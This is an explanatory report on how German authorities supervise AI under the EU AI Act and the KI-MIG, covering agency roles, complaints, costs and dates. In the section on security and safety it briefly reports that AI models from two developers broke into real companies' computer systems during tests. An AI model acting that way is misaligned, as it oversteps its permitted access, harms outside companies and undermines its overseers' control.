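# German state institutions for AI security and oversight

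## The authorities and their tasks

Many German offices share the public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), but two federal agencies do most of the work. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) deals with attacks on AI systems and attacks that criminals or foreign states carry out using AI. The Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, has been the main German supervisor under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems and models, since 29 July 2026. AISI Deutschland, a new institute built around the two agencies, began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Its job is to evaluate advanced AI models.

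### Two agencies with older jobs

The BSI, founded in 1991, is Germany's cybersecurity agency and answers to the Federal Ministry of the Interior (BMI). Long before it did much work on AI, it protected the federal government's networks, certified the security of IT products, warned the public about vulnerabilities and checked how well operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure protected their computers.

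The BSI took on AI as an extension of that work. Machine learning systems are built differently from conventional software, so auditors could not simply apply existing security standards to them. In 2019 the BSI therefore set up a centre of excellence to coordinate new test criteria, methods and tools. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its activities, the BSI names three fields of research: how people attack AI systems and how to protect them, how AI can improve IT security, and what new threats arise when attackers use AI.

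The Bundesnetzagentur is an economic regulator. It was set up in 1998 to open telecommunications and post to competition after the state monopolies ended, and it took on energy in 2005 and rail in 2006. It decides what network operators may charge, allocates radio frequencies and takes radio equipment off the market when it breaks the rules. This last task is closest to its new job as a market surveillance authority for AI. Under EU product law, such an authority checks products already on sale or in use and can order corrections or a withdrawal. The AI Act treats AI systems in much the same way as other products.

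The Bundesnetzagentur belongs to the portfolio of the economics ministry, but different ministries supervise its work on different subjects. The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) supervises its work on AI, according to the government's bill of March 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026). In the bill, the government estimated that the new law would require 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, about ten of them in support functions, and 13 at the BSI.

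### Why the Länder have a share

Germany is a federation of 16 states, the Länder. Under Article 83 of the constitution, the Basic Law, the Länder carry out federal laws in their own right unless the Basic Law provides otherwise, and German practice extends this principle to EU regulations. Article 87 lets the federation set up its own agencies, such as the Bundesnetzagentur, for matters on which it may legislate. But the Länder still do most product inspection, so an inspector who checks a lift or a toy usually works for a state government. The Länder are also responsible for broadcasting and the press.

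The KI-MIG names Germany's AI authorities. It is the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible unless the KI-MIG names another authority. Authorities under Länder law supervise the AI that the Länder's public bodies use and the AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. Federal and state product inspectorates check the AI in the products they already cover.

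This costs the Länder more than the federation. The government estimated the yearly cost to public administration at about 49 million euros, of which 33.1 million falls on the Länder and their municipalities. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder in the federal legislature, asked in March 2026 to strike the clause that assigns supervision of AI in products to the existing inspectorates. The clause is still in the published act, but a state that does not want to build its own expertise may delegate its AI supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur.

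### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. The duties are stricter for AI systems that pose greater risks.

The EU bans some AI practices outright. The original list includes social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, reading people's emotions at work or school. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new rule by selling a tool made for such material, or a general image generator that foreseeably and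 reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose.

High-risk AI systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and guard against cyberattacks. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that EU product law in Annex I already covers and that needs an independent check before sale. Under the Omnibus, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would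 endanger someone's health or safety. Machinery is now treated separately, and the European Commission is to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Transparency duties apply much more widely, because they also cover AI that is not high-risk. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) distinguishes four situations. People must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must inform people subjected to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

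General-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other applications, have their own chapter. Their providers must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society at large.

The Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is also the only supervisor of most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer that runs an assistant on its own language model. If a German employer uses that assistant to sort job applications, the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the employer as deployer. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems whose provider built the underlying model, including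 systems in critical infrastructure and in products under Annex I.

### The dates after the Omnibus

An EU law's entry into force often only starts a transition period, and a regulator can enforce a duty from its date of application, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its general date of application is 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change it. The Omnibus did change the dates for the duties on high-risk systems, so German guidance from before July 2026 that gives August 2026 for these duties is now out of date.

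EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. Germany contributed to the second problem. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but the Bundestag adopted the German act only on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The act took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline.

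The dates below follow the amended text, except the date for general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not change that date, which appears in a timetable by FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
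| Bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one AI regulatory sandbox (a supervised test setting for firms) running in each member state, alone or jointly | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems by area of use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

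Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and some systems in everyday use may stay outside the high-risk rules well after 2028.

### Regulating, advising and evaluating

The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate complaints and order companies to stop prohibited practices. For example, an employee might complain that her employer's software infers her mood from a webcam. If the agency finds that the practice is prohibited, it can order the employer to stop. Until December 2027, it can enforce bans and transparency duties but has no high-risk duties to enforce. The KI-MIG nevertheless already makes it responsible for high-risk systems in areas such as worker management, education and critical infrastructure.

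The BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, have published joint recommendations on AI coding assistants. The recommendations describe the opportunities and risks of these tools and suggest safeguards, but software companies are not legally required to follow them.

Evaluating a system means testing what it does. The BSI has tested whether traffic-sign recognition software still reads signs correctly in bad weather or when they are dirty or damaged. The evaluator reports the results, and somebody else has to decide what to do about them. AISIs, state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, mostly work this way and have no power to forbid anything. AISI Deutschland is also to advise the federal government.

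The German agencies combine support with supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes itself as an "enabler" as well as a supervisor, and runs an AI Service Desk that helps small firms estimate the risk level of their systems. It may later investigate the same firms that ask the desk for help.

### Security and safety

German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety, and officials now often use the English terms. AI security means protecting a system and its data from attack and misuse, while AI safety concerns unintended harm. Putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it creates a security problem. The news agency dpa-AFX, reporting the start of AISI Deutschland, gave a medical AI that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray as an example of a safety problem. Within the institute, the BSI is to handle security and the Bundesnetzagentur safety.

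Actual incidents do not always fit the division. According to the same report, the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had to admit that their models had broken into the computer systems of real companies during tests. The intrusions were unplanned, so they belong under safety by the German definition. For the companies affected, however, they were cyberattacks, which are the BSI's field. The BSI's earlier work also extends into safety, since it covered mud on traffic signs, which is not an attack, and its AI centre also deals with fairness and transparency. It seems best to read the division as a rule about which agency takes the lead.

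### Who does what, and since when

| Task | Responsible bodies | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning and coordinating supervision | Bundestag and Bundesrat by law; the coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur (KoKIVO) in practice | Legislating, coordinating |
| Pursuing violations of the AI Act | Bundesnetzagentur by default; BaFin, the financial supervisor, for AI in regulated finance; existing product inspectorates; Länder authorities for their public bodies and for media; the AI Office for general-purpose models and certain systems | Regulating |
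| Helping firms comply, test and certify | Bundesnetzagentur through its Service Desk and sandbox; notified bodies, which are approved independent testers, for product assessments | Advising, testing |
| Securing AI systems against attack | BSI | Advising, developing test methods |
| Tracking AI-related threats | BSI | Analysing, warning |
| Representing Germany abroad | Federal government; AISI Deutschland in work with European and transatlantic partners | Negotiating, cooperating |
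| Evaluating advanced models | AISI Deutschland, with the BSI for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety | Evaluating, advising |

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Germany joins the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Germany misses the EU deadline for naming its authorities |
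| 8 June 2026 | The National Security Council, a cabinet-level body under the Chancellor, decides to create an AI institute |
| 29 July 2026 | The KI-MIG takes effect and the Bundesnetzagentur becomes the main supervisor |
| 31 August 2026 | AISI Deutschland begins work in Berlin |

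## Deciding which authority supervises which AI system

The KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default supervisor and lists the exceptions in § 2. An exception may depend on the product that contains the AI, the business of the firm using it, or whether a public body is involved. Two users of the same software can therefore have different supervisors.

### The default and the exceptions

The default in paragraph 1 applies to most private firms outside finance and the media, and to many federal offices.

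Paragraph 2 makes an exception for existing product inspectorates. It covers the product laws listed in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. If software that analyses X-rays counts as a medical device, the medical device authority checks it under both medical device law and the AI Act. The same applies to AI used as a safety component, such as a system that stops a lift from moving with its doors open. The Omnibus removed machinery from Section A, so paragraph 2 no longer covers it.

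The Bundesrat wanted to strike this paragraph, arguing that it would create duplicate structures at the federal and Länder levels. The AI Act would have allowed Germany to assign supervision of these systems to the Bundesnetzagentur instead. In a reply that the Bundestag published on 1 April 2026, the government argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system apart from the product that contains it, and that the industries concerned wanted to keep the authorities they knew.

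The government has the better case on this point. An insulin pump may give a wrong dose because of its software, its sensor or the way the two interact, and two separate authorities might each see only half of the fault. But an inspectorate that has always tested lifts now needs staff who understand machine learning, and they are scarce.

The inspectorates must also enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency duties for the products they cover. The Bundesrat asked the government to consider having the Bundesnetzagentur enforce at least the bans, because the Länder would otherwise have to build more expertise. The government refused because it wanted each manufacturer to deal with one authority for all its duties under the Act.

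Under paragraph 3, BaFin, the financial supervisor, is responsible for AI that the companies it supervises use in direct connection with a regulated financial activity. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt lists 25 kinds of institution, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. BaFin also supervises the financial AI of the large banks that the European Central Bank otherwise supervises.

The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct", arguing that a bank would otherwise have to work out for each system whether BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it. Its example was software for risk management and internal control, which is hard to classify as financial or non-financial. The government replied that the AI Act itself requires a direct connection, and that BaFin should not have to become an expert on subjects such as recruitment. It expected to settle borderline cases quickly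 but did not explain how it would classify risk management software. This omission probably matters little in practice, because the high-risk areas in finance are credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, which clearly fall under BaFin's supervision.

If another body supervises a financial institution, paragraph 4 makes that body responsible for the institution's financial AI. But the Bundestag made clear in an amendment in June that insurance brokers, investment intermediaries and similar businesses that work under a trade licence come under the Bundesnetzagentur.

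Paragraph 5 creates an independent chamber for policing, migration and justice, which needs a fuller explanation below.

Paragraph 6 makes authorities under Land law responsible for the public bodies of the Länder and their municipalities, including ministries, state universities and town halls. The Bundesrat complained that this left the Länder with much more to supervise than the federation had kept for itself. It feared that many separate authorities would interpret the AI Act differently and compete for the same few specialists.

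In the tax offices, for example, up to 16 authorities could assess the same AI tool and reach different results, because the Länder develop their tax software jointly. Under a programme called KONSENS, one Land writes the software and the others use it. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority of the Land that developed the tool should decide for all of them, much as the tax code already provides for data protection. The government promised to examine the idea, but the published act has no such rule.

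The Bundesrat also proposed a clause letting a Land transfer its supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. The government said it was examining this too, but the published act does not contain it. A Land that wants to delegate therefore needs a legal basis outside the KI-MIG. Delegation may be difficult because the government has expressed serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal agency supervise the AI of Länder bodies.

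Paragraph 7 protects the federal tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that the Federal Central Tax Office is using unlawful AI to select tax returns for inspection, for example, it may use its enforcement powers only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry. The government's bill refers to tax secrecy and to the special constitutional position of the tax authorities. Even so, the ministry can take over a case against an office in its own portfolio by withholding its agreement. The same rule applies to the VBL, the pension institution for public employees.

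Paragraph 8 makes an exception for media companies, but it covers only journalism and advertising, so the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises a newspaper's recruitment software. The federal broadcaster Deutsche Welle follows its own law. Under paragraph 9, all of these authorities except the media supervisors may consult the AI Act's scientific panel of experts.

### A chamber for policing, migration and justice

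The KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, or AI market surveillance chamber, is part of the Bundesnetzagentur but makes its decisions independently. It supervises high-risk AI for law enforcement, for migration, asylum and border control, and for the courts and democratic processes. It also supervises biometric systems, such as face recognition, when they are used for these purposes. It does not supervise systems that public bodies of the Länder use.

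The chamber consists of the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. An office supports them, and agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. Under § 4 of the act, the chamber is completely independent and may neither ask for instructions nor accept them. It must report to the Bundestag every year. The first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

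The chamber checks AI systems but does not review every decision to use them. The AI Act requires a court or another authority to approve certain uses of biometric identification, for example when police want to search live camera images for a suspect. The chamber does not decide whether such an approval was lawful.

EU law requires Germany to appoint either its data protection authorities or another equally independent authority in these areas. The conditions for independence are in Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. The simplest choice would have been the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who is already independent.

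In the bill that the Bundestag printed in March 2026, the government explained why it had decided against the commissioner. It argued that splitting supervision between two federal authorities would make responsibilities unclear and lead to different readings of the AI Act. It also said that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, and that both authorities would have to recruit from the same small pool of AI specialists.

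The shortage of specialists is a serious reason for the government's choice, but the other reasons are weaker. The government accepted separate supervisors for products, finance, the media and the Länder, even though they might interpret the rules differently. Experience of product regulation is useful for checking a manufacturer's documentation, but in policing and asylum the main danger is that the state will wrong somebody, and data protection authorities have dealt with such cases for decades. The KI-MIG gives them a lesser role, requiring the market surveillance authorities to involve them when a case touches their field.

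Critics also doubted whether the chamber is independent enough. The Bundesrat asked the government to re-examine the chamber's compatibility with EU law and to consider including data protection authorities, to avoid infringement proceedings. The Left Party objected that the same people would lead the chamber and the agency, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the report of its digital committee. The Greens wanted a separate independent body, like the one Germany has for the EU's rules on online platforms. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the directive's conditions. It had modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers that already decide regulatory cases at the Bundesnetzagentur.

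§ 4 clearly bars ministers from telling the chamber how to decide about the Federal Police. But the chamber's members spend the rest of their working time running an agency whose AI work the BMDS supervises, and § 4 gives them no separate budget, fixed terms or protection against dismissal. The chamber's legal position will remain uncertain until a court decides whether the ban on instructions is enough or whether the members' other duties also matter.

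### Four cases

If a logistics company in Hamburg buys software that ranks job applicants, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible, because employment is a high-risk area, the company is not a financial institution and no product law applies. The Bundesnetzagentur is also responsible if a bank buys the same software, because recruitment is not a financial activity. If the city administration of Hamburg buys it, an authority under Hamburg law supervises its use.

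BaFin is responsible when a private bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and the government gave credit assessment as a clear case of this. BaFin does not normally supervise an online shop that scores its customers before it lets them pay by invoice, so the Bundesnetzagentur would check the shop's system. If a bank buys its scoring software from a developer that BaFin does not supervise, the wording of paragraph 3 implies that BaFin would check how the bank uses the software, while the Bundesnetzagentur would deal with the developer.

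If the Federal Police runs face recognition on recordings from a railway station to find a wanted man, the chamber supervises the system. If the police of a Land do the same, an authority under Land law is responsible for supervising their use of it instead of the chamber. This will be the more common case, because most German police officers work for the Länder. The Land authority must also meet the EU's conditions of independence. A Land could meet them by appointing its data protection commissioner, the kind of authority that the federal government rejected for its own police.

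If a Land's education ministry introduces software that grades essays in its state schools, an authority under Land law is responsible for supervising its use, because education is a high-risk area and the schools are public bodies of the Land. The Bundesnetzagentur would normally supervise the company that developed the software. If the company sells it to schools in all 16 Länder, up to 17 German authorities could have authority over the same product. Paragraph 6 matters most in cases like this, because the software and the questions about it are likely to be the same in every Land.

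Parents who want to complain about the grading can write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes the complaint to the right authority and tells them which one. The agency must also publish the contact details and tasks of all the authorities on its website.

### Coordination without command

KoKIVO, the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, organises cooperation among these authorities. They can ask it for expert help with difficult decisions about AI. It also works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in many fields, such as what counts as an AI system. It supports voluntary codes of conduct and must regularly involve trade unions, business, researchers, civil society and the Länder.

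The government expects the centre's staff to have broad knowledge but to lack specialists in particular areas of AI, so it has budgeted for external experts to help at first. Questions will vary widely because Annex I alone contains 20 product laws, covering products as different as pacemakers and toys.

In the original bill, KoKIVO could offer expert help only on request. The Bundestag changed the bill so that KoKIVO can also offer training and publish non-binding recommendations for inspections on its own initiative. It also extended KoKIVO's help to machinery inspectors, who will need it once the new AI requirements for machinery apply.

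KoKIVO can advise a Land authority but cannot overrule it. The government attributed this limit to the constitutional ban on mixed administration, which requires the federation and the Länder each to carry out their own tasks and take responsibility for them. A federal office therefore may not make a decision that belongs to a Land. If Bavaria and Bremen reach opposite conclusions about the same school software, KoKIVO can bring them together and suggest a solution. If they still disagree, a court may have to settle the matter.

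To avoid this, the Bundesrat wanted KoKIVO to develop a system in which one authority's assessment would count for all the others, and to study whether it could be made compulsory. The government refused, arguing in part that KoKIVO should not evaluate a structure it belongs to. It left open whether the Länder could agree among themselves to accept each other's assessments. They would probably benefit a good deal from such an agreement, since each would otherwise have to examine many of the same products.

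The Bundestag added a provision allowing KoKIVO to set up a federal-Länder committee on AI (*Bund-Länder-Ausschuss Künstliche Intelligenz*). The Bundesnetzagentur, the inspectorates, BaFin, the chamber and the Länder authorities are to take part. According to the digital committee, members of the new body should discuss real inspections and aim for a uniform approach, which again would not be binding. The Social Democrats said the idea came from a trial run in which authorities and companies tested the law and found problems.

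When the BSI suspects that a high-risk system does not meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, it tells the responsible AI authority, which decides whether to act and informs the BSI of the result. The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur also write joint instructions for checking these requirements, while BaFin writes its own for financial firms, with the agreement of the other two. Formally, the BSI's role belongs to the market surveillance authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The BSI fills it until Germany has named that authority.

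### How the law came about

The BMDS presented a draft in September 2025, after the EU deadline of 2 August. The government sent its bill to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026, marked as especially urgent, and to the Bundestag on 9 March. By then, the Bundesrat noted, the bill gave each Land the new task of supervising the AI of its own public bodies.

The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March. Three days later the digital committee heard ten experts, including representatives of consumer groups, the digital industry and AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. The federal data protection commissioner and the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the BSI also took part. The Greens later complained that the governing parties had adopted too little of the experts' advice.

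The Bundesrat presented its objections on 27 March. It wanted the federation to take over as much of the supervision as possible. It also reminded the government of a December 2025 agreement in which the Chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had named the AI Act as a subject on which to pool their work.

The government considered one central authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder, but rejected the idea mainly because there was not enough time before the EU deadline. This was a strange reason to give in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, although a treaty would certainly have delayed the law further. The government also considered leaving all supervision to the Länder, but decided this would make it harder to apply the AI Act uniformly.

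The government's constitutional argument is stronger, but it covers only part of what the Bundesrat wanted. The government's doubts concerned federal supervision of schools, police forces and other Länder bodies, not of AI in medical devices or toys, which it left with the existing inspectorates for practical reasons. A later government could therefore centralise product supervision through ordinary legislation, while federal supervision of the Länder's own public bodies might need a treaty or even an amendment to the Basic Law. The Bundesrat itself suggested such an amendment.

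The main alternatives had different supporters:

| Alternative | Who supported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One central authority | Bundesrat | The Bundesnetzagentur became the default authority, but the exceptions remained |
| Data protection authorities for policing and migration | Bundesrat and Left Party wanted them more closely involved; Greens wanted them to issue binding guidelines | The chamber supervises, and other authorities must consult them on matters in their field |
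| A new agency | A petitioner wanted a permanent authority to approve and control AI; Greens wanted a study of a joint body for EU digital laws | The government used existing agencies |
| Existing sector regulators | Government and, by its account, the affected industries | Adopted for regulated products, finance and the media |

The Bundesrat also asked for a year's delay before the Länder had to supervise their own bodies, so that they had time to choose authorities, hire staff and change their laws. The government refused, so the Länder had no transition period. It objected that the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise these bodies in the meantime, and it considered even temporary federal supervision of them constitutionally doubtful.

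The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats amended the bill in the digital committee on 10 June. Besides the changes to KoKIVO, they added a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the Bundesnetzagentur keeps. The amendments also require the government to review the division of responsibilities within 18 months and again, more thoroughly, within three years.

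The first review is due by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education start to apply. The duties for AI in regulated products will not yet apply. The government can find out by then whether the authorities cooperate well, but it will have very little evidence of how they perform their main task, supervising high-risk systems.

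In the committee, the governing parties voted for the bill, the far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left Party abstained. The AfD objected to the cost and to the number of authorities, while the Greens wanted more staff and stronger independence. The governing parties also adopted a resolution that asks the Bundesnetzagentur to develop indicators for the quality of its advice to firms and commits the digital committee to discuss the AI Act with outside experts every six months.

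The full Bundestag passed the bill a day after the committee vote, and it cleared the Bundesrat a month later. The law did not need the Bundesrat's consent, judging by the formula at the head of the published act. The Länder could have delayed it by objecting, but the Bundestag could have overruled them, which helps explain why the law includes so few of their demands. The Federal President signed the act on 22 July, a week before it took effect.

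### What supervision costs

The government expects the law to cost 49 million euros a year, of which the federation bears 15.9 million and the Länder and their municipalities 33.1 million. The law also has a one-off cost of about 4.1 million euros, almost all of it for the federation.

The bill also contains budget estimates for individual federal bodies. The government calculated them separately, so they do not add up to the 15.9 million euros.

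| Federal body | Work under the law | New posts | Yearly cost in million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | Supervision, coordination, support for firms | 43 | 12.5 |
| BSI | Cybersecurity of AI systems | 13 | 2.5 |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | Advice on AI for police and other security authorities | 8 | 1.5 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | Cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur | Not specified | 1.0 |
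| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | Passing on warnings about AI systems to the EU | 5 | 1.0 |

About half of the Bundesnetzagentur's yearly amount is for IT, the sandbox and a connection to the EU's database of AI systems. BaFin's costs fall under the rules that require supervised firms to pay for their own supervision.

Most of the work involved in this system, which the AfD called a bureaucratic monster, comes from the AI Act, and Germany would have to do it under any national law. A more centralised system might have avoided some of the work that falls to the Länder, but the government did not publish an estimate for one.

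The figures for the Länder are the least certain. The government surveyed Länder that account for 76.5 per cent of all the Länder's market surveillance work and extrapolated the results to the rest. The Bundesrat replied that the deadlines had been too short for a valid estimate and that nobody yet knew how supervision would work in practice. It objected especially to the one-off cost figure of 28,000 euros for all the Länder and their municipalities together.

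That figure is hard to believe because it amounts to 1,750 euros for each Land, barely enough to buy one new inspector a computer. The survey weighted the Länder by their existing market surveillance, which is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of supervising AI in lifts or toys but a poor one for police forces, schools and town halls, which no product inspectorate has supervised before. The government said it had no concrete evidence that the estimate was wrong, and did not change it.

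The Länder also wanted the federation to pay. The government refused, citing Article 104a of the Basic Law, under which the federation and the Länder each pay for their own tasks. Länder parliaments will therefore decide how much supervision their schools and police forces get, and a poorer Land may well spend less on it than a richer one.

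## Pursuing a suspected violation of the AI Act

Suppose the Hamburg logistics company from the earlier example bought its ranking software from a developer in Munich. The company rejects a woman minutes after she applies, and she suspects the software marked her down for the two years she spent caring for her children. The law is fairly precise about what could happen next.

Three laws apply to a suspected violation. The AI Act contains the duties and the largest fines. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, gives inspectors their basic powers and was written mainly for physical products. The KI-MIG fits both into German administrative law.

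| Step | AI Act | Regulation 2019/1020 | KI-MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Art. 85 | Art. 11 | § 8 |
| Forwarding, involving other authorities | Art. 77 | | §§ 8, 9 |
| Request for documents and data | Arts. 21, 74(12) | Art. 14(4)(a), (b) | § 11(1) |
| Inspection and testing | Art. 74(5) | Art. 14(4)(d), (e), (j) | § 11(2), (3) |
| Access to source code | Art. 74(13) | | § 11(1) |
| Hearing the companies | Art. 79(2) | Art. 18 | |
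| Finding and corrective order | Art. 79(2) | Arts. 14(4)(g), 16 | § 11(1) |
| Sales ban, withdrawal or recall | Art. 79(5) | Arts. 14(4)(h), 16 | §§ 7, 11(1) |
| Fine | Art. 99 | | §§ 15–17 |
| Appeal | Art. 99(10) | Art. 18 | §§ 11(7), 16 |

### The complaint

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act may complain, including a trade union or a competitor. The applicant writes to the Bundesnetzagentur, which is the central complaints office and, in this case, also the responsible supervisor. She does not need to prove anything, but under § 8 of the KI-MIG her complaint should be reasonably precise and give reasons. This may be difficult, because employers do not yet have to tell applicants that a high-risk system helped assess them, and she may know only when she applied and when the rejection arrived.

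Consumer advocates influenced the wording of § 8. The consumer federation vzbv (2025) asked for a simple complaints system when the law was still a draft. In a statement for the Bundestag's hearing in March, Blinn (2026) argued that a reference to the rules on accessible websites would not be enough. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires a system that is easy to find, accessible to disabled people and user-friendly.

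The advocates had less success with complaints that another authority is responsible for. vzbv feared that authorities would pass complainants back and forth, and wanted all correspondence to continue through the Bundesnetzagentur's portal. Under the published act, the agency only has to tell the complainant where it has sent her complaint. If she had applied to Hamburg's city administration, she would have had to deal with a Hamburg authority from then on.

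If the complaint also concerns a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality or data protection authority, the Bundesnetzagentur must also forward it to that body. An authority that receives an AI complaint directly must either pass it to the agency or send the agency a copy. The agency should therefore have a record of every formal AI complaint made to a German market surveillance authority.

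The AI Act does not entitle the applicant to an investigation, a decision or compensation. Authorities must take complaints into account but may set priorities. To get compensation, she has to sue the employer, probably under the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's anti-discrimination law. That law has a short deadline for claims, so she should not wait for the agency's findings.

Useful evidence is more likely to come from inside one of the companies. The law that introduced the KI-MIG also extended Germany's whistleblower protection act to cover violations of the AI Act, so a programmer who reports an illegal function is now legally protected against dismissal or other retaliation.

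### What the agency can enforce now

The agency must first work out which duties apply. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025), a set of training slides, places prohibited practices under Article 5, high-risk systems under Article 6 and systems with transparency duties under Article 50.

Ranking CVs is not prohibited. The agency could act at once, however, if it found that the software did one of the following:

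- It infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. The Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, where Article 5 bans this.
- It uses applicants' photographs to deduce their race, religion or political opinions. Guessing someone's origin from her name does not fall under this ban, because a name is not biometric data, although anti-discrimination law may forbid using the guess.
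- It scores applicants on their private behaviour in an unrelated setting, such as old posts on social media. This may be social scoring, depending on how the score works and how badly it affects people.

Under Article 50, if the software includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, the developer must make sure they know they are talking to a machine. If the software writes rejection letters, the developer may have to mark the text as machine-generated, though developers of older generators have until December to do so. Article 50 imposes no duties for a program that only sorts CVs in the background.

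The applicant's main complaint concerns the high-risk rules, which apply from 2 December 2027. The developer will then have to examine its training data for bias and keep logs, among other duties. The employer will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system, tell its workers' representatives before using it and inform applicants. A developer can sometimes avoid these duties by showing that its system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, which includes ranking applicants.

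Article 86 will also give the applicant a right to have the employer explain what part the software played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. This right depends on the system's status as high-risk, so she probably cannot insist on it before December 2027. Both vzbv and Blinn wanted the law to state clearly that market surveillance authorities must enforce the right. The KI-MIG does much of this by allowing the authorities to fine deployers who fail to give an explanation in biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services such as credit.

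The exemption for older systems may still cover the software in 2028. The first dispute in such a case could well be whether two years of updates add up to a significant change in the software's design.

### Documents, tests and source code

The general powers in Regulation 2019/1020 apply to every AI system, whatever its risk level. The agency can demand technical documents, ask who else has bought the software and carry out unannounced inspections. It can enter business premises, normally only during business hours. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, so the agency can question the logistics company as well as the developer.

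The agency can learn a lot about the software without examining its internal workings. It could obtain an account under a false identity and submit hundreds of pairs of CVs that are identical except for a gap for childcare. If the ranking drops whenever the gap appears, that is some evidence for the applicant's suspicion. To find out whether the gap caused her rejection, the agency would also need the employer's settings and the log of her application, since the employer may have chosen how much weight to give continuous employment. The KI-MIG allows the agency to run such tests remotely through a programming interface and to hire outside specialists for the technical work.

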